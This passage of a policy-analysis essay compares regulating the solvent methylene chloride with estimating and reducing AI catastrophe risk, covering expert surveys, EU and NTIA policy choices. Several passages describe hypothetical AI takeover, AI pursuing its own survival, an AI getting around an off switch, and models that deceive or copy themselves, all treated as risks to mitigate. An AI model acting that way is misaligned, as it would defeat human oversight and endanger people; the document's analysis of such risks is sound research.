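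If the risk is unreasonable, the law requires the agency to write a rule restricting the chemical "to the extent necessary" to end that risk (quoted in EPA, 2025). Officials don't have to consider costs until this stage, when they must consider those of their rule and of at least one alternative. Before banning a use, they must also consider whether people will have a feasible and safer substitute.

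Under the Act, officials therefore consider policy options last. They may still list them earlier, because the ban on considering costs applies only to the decision about risk, and planners could ask assessors to collect the exposure data needed to compare the options later. But the EPA normally has three years for an evaluation and two more for a final rule, and staff who must first give a yes-or-no answer about risk have little reason to spend that time on anything else.

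In 2018 the agency published "problem formulations" for its first ten chemicals, including methylene chloride, 1-bromopropane and perchloroethylene. It used them mainly to narrow the assessments, leaving out exposures that other environmental laws cover, such as those through outdoor air and drinking water. It did this whether or not those exposures would help distinguish between options. For methylene chloride, this excluded people living near the factories, so a remedy that moved vapour from the workshop to the street would have appeared to have no side effects.

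In 2019, in a challenge to the 2017 procedures, the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the EPA could not ignore old uses that still expose people, such as asbestos in existing buildings. The court did not decide whether the agency could leave out exposures that other laws cover. The EPA settled that question later, under a new administration. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace-health specialists, reported that the 2024 procedures require evaluations to include every use and every route of exposure.

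That requirement may not last. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposal to let the EPA again leave out uses and exposures that are unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, and says the agency planned to publish the final version in April 2026. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit sent a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE back to the EPA after finding that the agency had not dealt adequately with exposure through waste, recycling and sewage sludge, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* (2026). An agency that narrows an evaluation may therefore still have to explain to a court what it left out.

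The White House has its own requirement, which is closer to the committee's approach. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their most important rules, generally those with effects of at least $100 million a year, and of reasonable alternatives. They must also consider not regulating at all. Guidance that the president's budget office issued in 2003 advises agencies to analyse at least three options: the one they prefer, a stricter one and a looser one. President Biden's administration replaced that guidance in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate it.

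Agencies usually make this comparison after finishing their risk assessments, so they can use only the information that assessors happened to collect. An agency can also satisfy the advice by analysing its preferred limit and one number on either side, which Finkel called "trying out numbers".

### The rule of 2024

The EPA began with the most dangerous use of methylene chloride, paint stripping. In January 2017 it proposed restricting paint strippers made with either methylene chloride or N-methylpyrrolidone. Because the two solvents do the same job, this was a small step towards planning by function. The final rule, in 2019, covered only consumer paint strippers made with methylene chloride. A trade group for solvent makers unsuccessfully challenged the rule in *Labor Council v. EPA*, complaining among other things that the restrictions on consumer sales also affected businesses.

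Meanwhile the agency was evaluating all the other uses. In its June 2020 evaluation, it found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of 53 uses (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). In 2022 the EPA replaced those separate findings with a single one for the whole chemical. It also stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment.

The full rule, EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), followed in May of that year. It banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, less than a tenth of OSHA's. The 15-minute limit was 16 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 125. Industry sued because it considered the rule too strict, while the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued because it considered the rule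 too weak.

The case was an early test of the amended Act. At the start of 2026, no court had yet ruled on any rule that had gone through the evaluation process introduced in 2016, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that the EPA told the Fifth Circuit in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of its legal positions. At the hearing the next month, one judge called the rule "very, very, very stringent", according to Borst's *Judges grill Trump admin over 'blurry' defense of toxics rule* (2025).

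On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk, and sent the matter back to the EPA. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, describes three main faults that the judges found:

- The EPA had reached one conclusion about the whole chemical, when the Act required it to evaluate each use.
- It had assumed that workers wear no protective equipment, without enough evidence and against its own past practice.
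- It had not shown that the uses it restricted needed such severe controls.

The judges also held the agency to a demanding standard of proof. Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that the Act requires "substantial evidence", which is more than courts ask of most agencies, and that the EPA may not disregard information in its files without a strong reason.

None of the bans or limits in the 2024 rule now applies, though OSHA's 1997 limits remain in force. Hitchcock (2026), in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, objects that the court sent the EPA back to the beginning after 12 years of work. Her group, Toxic-Free Future, campaigns against toxic chemicals, but officials in any agency would find that result discouraging after so much analysis.

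### What starting from the options would have changed

The dispute over protective equipment would probably have come up much earlier if the risk assessments had been built around policy options. An assessor who only has to decide whether a chemical is dangerous can cautiously assume that nobody wears a respirator, but estimating the benefit of requiring respirators means finding out how many workers already wear them.

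Suppose a respirator stops 90 percent of the vapour, and call an unprotected worker's exposure 100. If nobody wears one now, requiring them cuts average exposure from 100 to 10, a benefit of 90. But if 80 percent of workers already wear one, average exposure today is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28, and the benefit is only 18. In that case, the cautious assumption that nobody wears one overstates the benefit fivefold. A survey of workplaces could have established how many workers already wore respirators, and would have given the EPA evidence to show the court.

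The agency would also have had a reason to study competing solvents together. Methylene chloride, 1-bromopropane and N-methylpyrrolidone were all among its first ten chemicals, and businesses can replace one with another for some jobs. The EPA evaluated each separately. In mid-2026, more than two years after its strict rule for methylene chloride, it still had not issued final rules for the other two, according to Beveridge & Diamond. A similar gap followed OSHA's limit in 1997. An assessment organized around stripping paint or cleaning metal would have compared all three solvents with water-based products and mechanical methods.

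Starting from the options would have made less difference to how strict the rule was. Suppose a limit of 10 parts per million prevented most of the illness at a fifth of the cost of a limit of 2. Under the Committee's approach, officials could weigh the savings against the additional illness. Under the Act, they would have to set a lower limit if they found that 10 still left an unreasonable risk. They could use a comparison to choose between ways of ending the unreasonable risk, but not to justify accepting some of it to save money.

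Better planning might not have saved the rule in court either. Evidence on each use and each control would have addressed much of the judges' criticism. But the EPA's decision to issue one finding for the whole chemical rested on its reading of the law, which no assessment could have corrected. A longer list of options would also have given both sides more estimates to attack, as the asbestos case shows.

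### How good the evidence is

There is little evidence that starting from the options leads to better decisions, and most of it is indirect. Much of the support comes from expert panels. The panels of 2011 and 2013 endorsed the three phases, but they built on the 2009 report and did not test it independently. The FDA panel's case studies show that analysts can fill in its tables for real kinds of decision, but not that the FDA made better choices as a result.

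The National Research Council committee wrote that more planning produces assessments that are "more useful and better accepted by decision-makers", citing the EPA's own documents about planning in general. The EPA's 2024 study of the five-day rat test is more rigorous, but it is a simulation that compares ways of testing a chemical.

The history of methylene chloride is good evidence that regulators can miss a dangerous substitute when they consider one substance at a time. It is weaker evidence that comparing options would have prevented this, because anyone looking back knows which substitute to include. The asbestos ban is evidence against the approach, since the law required a comparison of options and decades of inaction followed. But the law also put a heavy burden of proof on the agency, so the comparison may not have been the main cause.

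The EPA could test the approach on the fourteen chemicals for which, by Beveridge & Diamond's count, the Act requires it to propose rules. It could pick seven at random and give the teams working on them a published list of options and substitutes before they design any further analysis, while the other teams work as usual. Seven chemicals in each group would be too few to show a difference in people's health, but outside reviewers could compare how long the teams took, how many plausible substitutes they missed, and how often they lacked the data to tell two options apart.

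## What a standalone probability of AI catastrophe can and cannot do

Most published probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI, usually nicknamed "p(doom)", come from asking people for their judgement. No such catastrophe has happened, so scientists lack the kind of data they can collect on a solvent by testing it on rats and counting the people who drink it.

### What the numbers measure

In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90 percent of answers from the 1,321 researchers who received that question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk also put the question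 to 241 AI language models, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys.

More recent figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) in May and June 2026. The Institute asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can match the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

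These two surveys measure different things. The first would count an AI system that permanently took power without killing anyone, but the second would not. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would count only in the second. The 2023 question also had no end date. Estimates of different outcomes are often confused in this way. The astronomer Martin Rees once put the chance of a collapse of civilisation at 1 in 2, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 6. Ord explains in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* that Rees included collapses from which people might recover.

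Definitions don't explain all of the gap between estimates. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and a "concerned" group put it at 25 percent. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted. The sceptics also thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly.

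Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split among the 111 AI experts who took part, only about a tenth of those invited. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. About 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would still pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts knew least about such ideas. Field suggests that safety researchers should explain their concepts better, but the survey can't show that this would make people more worried, since people who are already worried may read more about the subject.

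One statement that divided the experts was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Safety researchers gave it an average of 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), while academics gave it 2.9. Because the statement is about a remedy, part of the disagreement over the size of the risk is a disagreement about the options for reducing it.

### The policy inside the number

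The chance of a catastrophe depends on what governments and companies do about it, but forecasters often don't state their assumptions about those actions. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal names both the technology and society's reaction as sources of massive uncertainty.

Ord assumed that people would make substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and thought the total would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual. Kestin and Soares (2026) used the opposite assumption in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the 2023 question but asking respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". They acknowledge that this instruction may have raised the answers, although people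 who chose to attend such a talk were probably already more worried than most.

| Estimate | Outcome | Answer | Stated assumption about policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5% | None |
| Kestin and Soares, before the talk | The same | Median between 40% and 60% | Companies proceed "largely unimpeded" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | None |
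| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | About 10% | People make substantial efforts to reduce the risk |

The Institute told forecasters what rate of AI progress to assume, but not how governments would respond. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster killed 10 percent of humanity. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So some of their forecasts already include the expected benefits of future regulation.

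Suppose two forecasters both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10 percent. The first means the risk under present rules. The second expects new rules to halve the risk, which she thinks would be 20 percent without them. An official who reads her 10 percent as the risk under present rules will underestimate the benefit of the new ones. If the official then drops the new rules because 10 percent seems low, her forecast will no longer apply.

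A reader raised a similar problem in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Analysts can avoid this confusion by estimating how often asteroids would hit if nobody did anything. They can't do the same for AI, because AI wouldn't exist if nobody did anything, and because companies try to make their products controllable as an ordinary part of business. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe were useless.

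Ordinary product development is part of present practice, so it belongs in the no-intervention option. Forecasters can therefore estimate the risk of catastrophe if governments add no new rules, though the estimate may be unreliable. Some researchers already ask for such estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave estimates both for business as usual and for a scenario with practical safety measures.

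When an estimate changes, people also need to know why. *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk by Ord on how the risks have changed, gives two reasons why the existential risk from climate change has fallen. People have cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which lowered the risk. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the risk was smaller than people had feared. Only the first is evidence that policies worked, and a falling p(doom) doesn't distinguish between the two.

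### The case for a headline number

Governments have to decide how much attention AI deserves compared with pandemics or nuclear war, and they can't do that by comparing two AI rules. A rough estimate of the total risk from AI may be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 percent if it is slow. Either figure would justify serious attention to AI, although the FDA panel's comparison of food factories showed that the largest risk isn't always the one inspectors can reduce most.

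A total can also show that a risk is intolerable before anyone has found a remedy. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. With 8 billion people alive, even the lower figure amounts to an expected 30 million deaths. Analysts here reverse the screening test for the solvent by starting from an optimistic estimate and checking whether the risk is still large. The test fails if even the optimistic estimate is far too high, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is possible.

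The probability of catastrophe matters most when people are considering a large sacrifice. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the economic growth that very advanced AI might bring. The answer depends on how much people value becoming extremely rich. In a simplified version of their model, satisfaction is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and extinction counts as zero. If *C* is 10 today, satisfaction is 0.9, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 1. The planner would therefore build the AI only if the chance of extinction was below 10 percent.

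If satisfaction is instead the natural logarithm of *C*, it has no upper limit. Raising *C* from 10 to 10 million raises satisfaction from 2.3 to 16.1, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 86 percent. Growiec and Prettner prefer models with a limit because such models fit most estimates of how people treat risk. They conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety, and that the planner might choose not to develop the AI if the risk can't be eliminated. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about whether to build the AI if one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other puts it at 20 percent.

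This is a strong argument for estimating the total, but the planner is comparing two options, building the AI and not building it. The 10 percent in the simplified model is the point at which the planner's choice switches between them. The total also limits how much any safety rule can reduce the risk. If the risk under present rules is 5 percent, no rule can lower it by more than 5 percentage points.

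High estimates can also prompt people to propose options that no one was considering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its proposal partly by citing the estimates of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20 percent) and the head of the AI company Anthropic, Dario Amodei (10 to 25 percent). A regulator that started from its existing powers might compare two kinds of safety test and never consider a treaty.

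### The case for starting from the options

Someone who hears that the risk is 20 percent still doesn't know what to do about it. Growiec and Prettner show why by splitting the total into four probabilities:

- *p*₁: AI arrives that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p*₂: If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: If it takes over, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
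- *p*₄: If its goals are good at first, it can't correct them when they later go wrong.

Catastrophe follows a takeover either because the goals were bad from the start or because they went wrong later, so:

p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄]

They then make up values for the four probabilities so that the totals roughly match those well-known people have given, and warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. Three of their scenarios produce totals between 15 and 20 percent. In the first two, the AI is certain to arrive. The first makes a takeover fairly unlikely (*p*₂ = 0.3) but the AI's goals doubtful (*p*₃ = 0.3 and *p*₄ = 0.5). The second makes a takeover likely (*p*₂ = 0.8) but the goals probably good (*p*₃ and *p*₄ are both 0.1). In the third, all four probabilities are 0.5.

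Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. One keeps people in charge of important decisions, which caps *p*₂ at 0.3. The other improves the AI's goals, which caps *p*₃ and *p*₄ at 0.1 each.

| Scenario | Risk under present rules | Risk if people stay in charge | Risk if the goals improve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover unlikely, goals doubtful | 19.5% | 19.5% | 5.7% |
| Takeover likely, goals probably good | 15.2% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
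| Even odds at every step | 18.8% | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Each programme removes most of the risk in one scenario and none in the other, so the government wouldn't know which to fund even if it knew whether the total was 15 or 20 percent. The causes matter less if a programme has a proportional effect. For example, a programme that halved the chance of a takeover, whatever that chance was, would halve the total in every row, because both routes to catastrophe start with a takeover.

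Published estimates of the total risk from AI often don't specify which causes they include. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or might also include systems that obey a malicious owner or make nuclear war more likely. Training systems to be more obedient might keep them from pursuing their own goals, but it would also make them more useful to a malicious owner.

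Starting from the options has its own weakness, since every option on the list may be too small. If the risk is 15 percent and the best of three rules lowers it to 14.9 percent, a comparison will correctly identify that rule but won't show that the government needs something more drastic. Analysts can avoid this by reporting the risk that remains under each option as well as the reduction. But the remaining risk is a total, and it is about as hard to estimate as p(doom).

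### The case for relying on neither

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton argue that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event resembles losing control of an AI system more capable than people. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecasters had a good track record.

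A forecaster's good record on ordinary events is weak evidence of accuracy on very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence which forecaster was better. They also argue that governments owe people an explanation when they impose costly rules, and that "a forecaster guessed 10 percent" is a poor explanation. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

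Narayanan and Kapoor also reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also ask whether their policies would be adequate if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk. A government that leaves its rules unchanged is acting as if the risk were below the switching point for stricter ones, even if nobody has estimated it.

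Lohn would keep asking for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that it won't. Someone who has seen three sides of a die, one of them with a star, might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3. But they know only that between one and four of the six sides have a star. Similarly, an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent might have strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence.

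The answers could help a government decide whether to wait for more research, since an expert with little evidence has more to learn. But like p(doom), they don't support any particular rule.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) offer a practical way to plan without probabilities. They criticise governments for ranking risks by likelihood and then preparing for those at the top. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's list from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for a virus that people could spread without having symptoms, like the one that causes COVID-19.

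The method starts with a varied set of crises in four areas: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological threats and cyberattacks. It covers each area with eight scenarios, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. Raters then judge each action a government might be able to take, such as containing an AI model already in use. They consider whether the action would apply in each scenario, whether the government could take it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do. Finally, the planners apply a decision rule, such as counting the scenarios in which an action helps without serious side effects.

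In a pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might be able to act before it agrees on how likely each crisis is. But when they counted only actions that would decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing models in use qualified in 32 percent. They treat the rankings as an illustration because their own team had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

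Counting scenarios doesn't fully remove the need to estimate how likely they are. The method gives each scenario the same weight, so an action that helps in 30 unlikely crises will beat one that helps only in the two most likely. The result also depends on which scenarios are chosen. According to the paper, 12 of the 15 scenarios in an earlier US planning exercise involved terrorism. The method is also for responding to crises, so it doesn't estimate how much a licensing law would reduce the chance of one, or how much a government should pay for that reduction.

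### Is a difference easier to estimate than a total?

People who want to build risk assessments around policy options often assume that analysts can compare two policies even if they can't estimate the total risk. As with the solvent's disputed potency, an error in the total may not change which option removes the most risk. Suppose one AI rule would remove 30 percent of the risk and another 10 percent. The first removes three times as much whether the total is 0.1 percent or 25 percent, so if the two cost the same, the government doesn't need the total to choose between them.

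Deciding whether a rule is worth its cost requires an estimate of the total probability of catastrophe. Analysts have to multiply that total by the share of it the rule would remove, and because both numbers are uncertain, the result is more uncertain than either. If the total is between 0.1 and 25 percent, and the rule would remove between 5 and 50 percent of it, the benefit is a reduction of between 0.005 and 12.5 percentage points. The highest estimate of the benefit is then 2,500 times the lowest, compared with 250 times for the total.

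Shared errors can still make the difference between two risk estimates less uncertain, in absolute terms, than either estimate. Suppose the estimates of risk with and without a rule each have a standard deviation (a typical error) of *s*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The standard deviation of the difference is then *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)). If *s* is 8 percentage points and *r* is 0.95, this comes to about 2.5 points, less than a third of the error in either estimate. But if analysts expect the rule to cut the risk from 10 percent to 8 percent, that error is larger than the effect, so they can't be confident that the rule helps.

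Errors may also fail to cancel because people's views about the danger affect their views about the remedies. Invented numbers for the two camps that Field found can illustrate this. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool puts the total risk at 0.1 percent. She thinks requiring an off switch would remove 90 percent of it, and halting work on larger models would remove 50 percent. Someone who expects an uncontrollable agent puts the total at 25 percent. He thinks the AI would get around the off switch, so requiring one would remove only 2 percent of the risk, while a halt would remove 60 percent. They disagree about which policy would reduce the risk more, as well as about the size of the risk. People can even disagree about whether a policy helps or harms, as Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk shows.

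Better evidence on AI policies could narrow these disagreements, but little exists so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and finds unsolved problems at every stage of managing these risks, including reducing them. Nobody can compare the number of AI catastrophes with and without a law, the way an engineer can measure how much solvent a filter removes. Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as how often outside testers find a fault deliberately planted in a model, or how quickly a company can shut down a system in a drill. But they still need judgement to estimate from those results how much a policy reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

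Comparisons are therefore most reliable when two policies serve the same purpose. If one testing scheme catches 80 percent of dangerous models and another catches half of the same models at the same cost, the first is better whatever the total risk is. The choice between testing and halting development depends much more on the total risk and its causes, because a halt costs far more and guards against dangers that tests might miss.

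Analysts can find out how much disagreement about the overall probability of catastrophe matters by asking each expert to estimate the risk under every policy, including no intervention. If sceptics and worried experts rank the policies in the same order, a government that has already decided to act can choose one without settling who is right. If the two groups favour different policies, the government will have to investigate the questions that divide them, such as whether people could switch the AI off.

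## Attempts to compare AI policy options

The National Research Council committee wanted people to judge a risk assessment by whether it helps officials choose between options. Few AI risk analysts have tried to meet that standard. But one large survey estimated risks with and without new safety measures, and officials in Brussels and Washington have compared specific policies.

### 272 experts and two scenarios

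*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79 percent of the experts completed all three.

For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. This is much less severe than human extinction, so the probabilities are higher than most in the surveys of extinction risk.

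The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, business as usual, companies and governments keep up their present practices and add nothing aimed specifically at AI. That is the no-intervention option. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for four of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Share of the risk removed |
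| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 | About 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | About 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | About 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 | About 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm, through misuse or accident, from AI systems that can, for example, deceive people or copy themselves. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Power centralization" means that the owners of powerful AI gain too much wealth and control. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems.

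A government that ranked these risks by size would address power centralization before competitive dynamics. If it ranked them by how much the experts expected mitigations to help, competitive dynamics would move from last place to joint first. The largest risks are not always the ones that action reduces most, and the FDA's advisers gave this reason for ranking food factories by how many illnesses an inspection would prevent.

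The researchers suggest three reasons why some risks fell further than others. Those risks may be easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or they may have started higher and had further to fall. The survey can't separate these explanations. But a higher starting point can't explain why competitive dynamics fell further than power centralization, which started higher. One expert thought power centralization would persist because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

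The order of the risks is uncertain. Under business as usual, the 95 percent confidence intervals for competitive dynamics (12.0 to 21.6 percent) and power centralization (12.1 to 24.8 percent) largely overlap. Different experts also rated different risks, with 34 to 163 answering for each, so differences between risks may partly reflect differences between the experts. The estimated fall in any one risk is more reliable, because the same experts answered for both scenarios.

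A bigger problem is that the experts didn't know what the mitigations were. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP to spend on safety, would skew the answers. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

For example, suppose every expert agrees that a licensing law would cut a 20 percent risk to 8 percent, and that voluntary standards would cut it only to 16 percent. If half of them assume the law when they estimate the risk and half assume the standards, their average estimate is 12 percent, though none of them expects that result from either policy. An official who relied on this average and introduced voluntary standards would expect to cut the risk by 8 percentage points but would cut it by only 4.

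The wording also presents the efforts to the experts as cost-effective, but officials need to find out whether they are. The researchers say they didn't ask which mitigations would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have, and suggest that a second Delphi study could.

Even if the questions named policies, officials would have trouble estimating benefits from the answers. The scale treats a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths as equally catastrophic. If analysts valued each life at $10 million, the deaths would count as a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. Two policies could therefore each cut the chance of a "catastrophe" by 5 percentage points, yet one could prevent far more harm than the other.

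The survey is still useful for deciding where to look for policies. The experts expected five risks to stay above 10 percent with pragmatic mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. If those figures are roughly right, a list of only inexpensive measures is probably too short.

### Europe's choice between five laws

The European Commission compared specific policies in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, now the EU's main law on AI. Its officials considered five options and scored each one against a baseline with no new AI law. The table translates some of their scores, which they gave as plus signs, into words:

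| Option | Safety and rights | Enforcement | Trade within the EU | Cost-effective? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: voluntary label for trustworthy AI | Same | Same | Partly better | Yes |
| 2: separate rules for particular sectors | Partly better | Partly better | Partly better | Yes |
| 3: one law for high-risk AI | Better | Better | Better | Yes |
| 3+: the same law, plus voluntary codes for other AI | Better | Better | Much better | Yes |
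| 4: one law for all AI | Much better | Much better | Better | No |

The Commission chose option 3+. This is close to the procedure that the National Research Council committee recommended.

The officials also recognized that conditions would change without a new law. They expected existing product-safety rules to improve, but also more violations of people's rights and differing national AI laws. They warned against forecasts that assumed AI sales would grow smoothly. In March 2020, for instance, a forecaster predicted that the market for facial recognition would grow by 14.5 percent a year. By June, after complaints about discrimination, IBM had left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to police.

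The evidence was much better on costs than on benefits. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that option 3+ would cost businesses and public authorities between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. It described benefits such as fewer safety risks and more trust in AI only in words. It didn't estimate how many injuries or cases of discrimination each option would prevent, so nobody could calculate any option's net benefit.

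Even so, the costs help explain the choice between options 3+ and 4. The Commission thought that high-risk systems made up between 5 and 15 percent of AI applications and that the cost per application would be the same under both options. Option 4, a law for all AI, would therefore cover about 7 to 20 times as many applications. If costs rose in proportion, the total would be between €0.7 billion and €10 billion. Nearly all the extra protection would be against AI that the Commission considered fairly safe, and its officials judged that this protection wasn't worth the extra money. They also saw a risk-risk tradeoff, since the burden might discourage low-risk tools that protect people's rights, such as software for detecting bias.

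The choice between options 3 and 3+ was based on much less evidence. Their scores in the table differ only on trade within the EU, where the Commission expected voluntary codes to increase trust. It admitted that it didn't know how many companies would follow the codes. But because they were voluntary, little would be lost if hardly any did, so officials could choose without a better estimate.

It mattered more that none of the five options included separate rules for frontier models. The Commission planned to certify each high-risk system for a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications, but a frontier model has no specific purpose. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it kept the basic design of option 3+ but added duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The 2021 assessment had therefore never compared the rules that bear most directly on catastrophic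 risk with any alternative.

### Whether to restrict open models

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, compared policies for AI models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a company publishes them, anyone with powerful enough computers can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards.

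In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, officials considered three approaches:

- *Restrict open weights.* This could make it harder for criminals and hostile states to get dangerous capabilities. It could also hold back safety research and push developers to other countries, and it would do little if other countries kept releasing similar models.
- *Monitor the models and prepare to act.* The government would gain time to build up expertise, but it would have to pay for the monitoring, and companies would have to disclose more.
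- *Accept or promote openness.* This would burden developers least and give researchers the most access, but the government would know less about emerging dangers.

NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence about marginal risk, the risk that open weights add, either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The agency didn't put numbers on any of the three approaches. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its explanation that measuring the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if officials could perfectly predict future models' performance. Marginal risk is the difference between two risks, so NTIA's experience suggests that such differences can be hard to estimate.

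NTIA's recommendation amounts to a qualitative value-of-information argument. NTIA reasoned that a ban would stop researchers from studying open models, and so deprive officials of some of the evidence they needed to decide whether a ban was wise. Officials can also impose a restriction later, though nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

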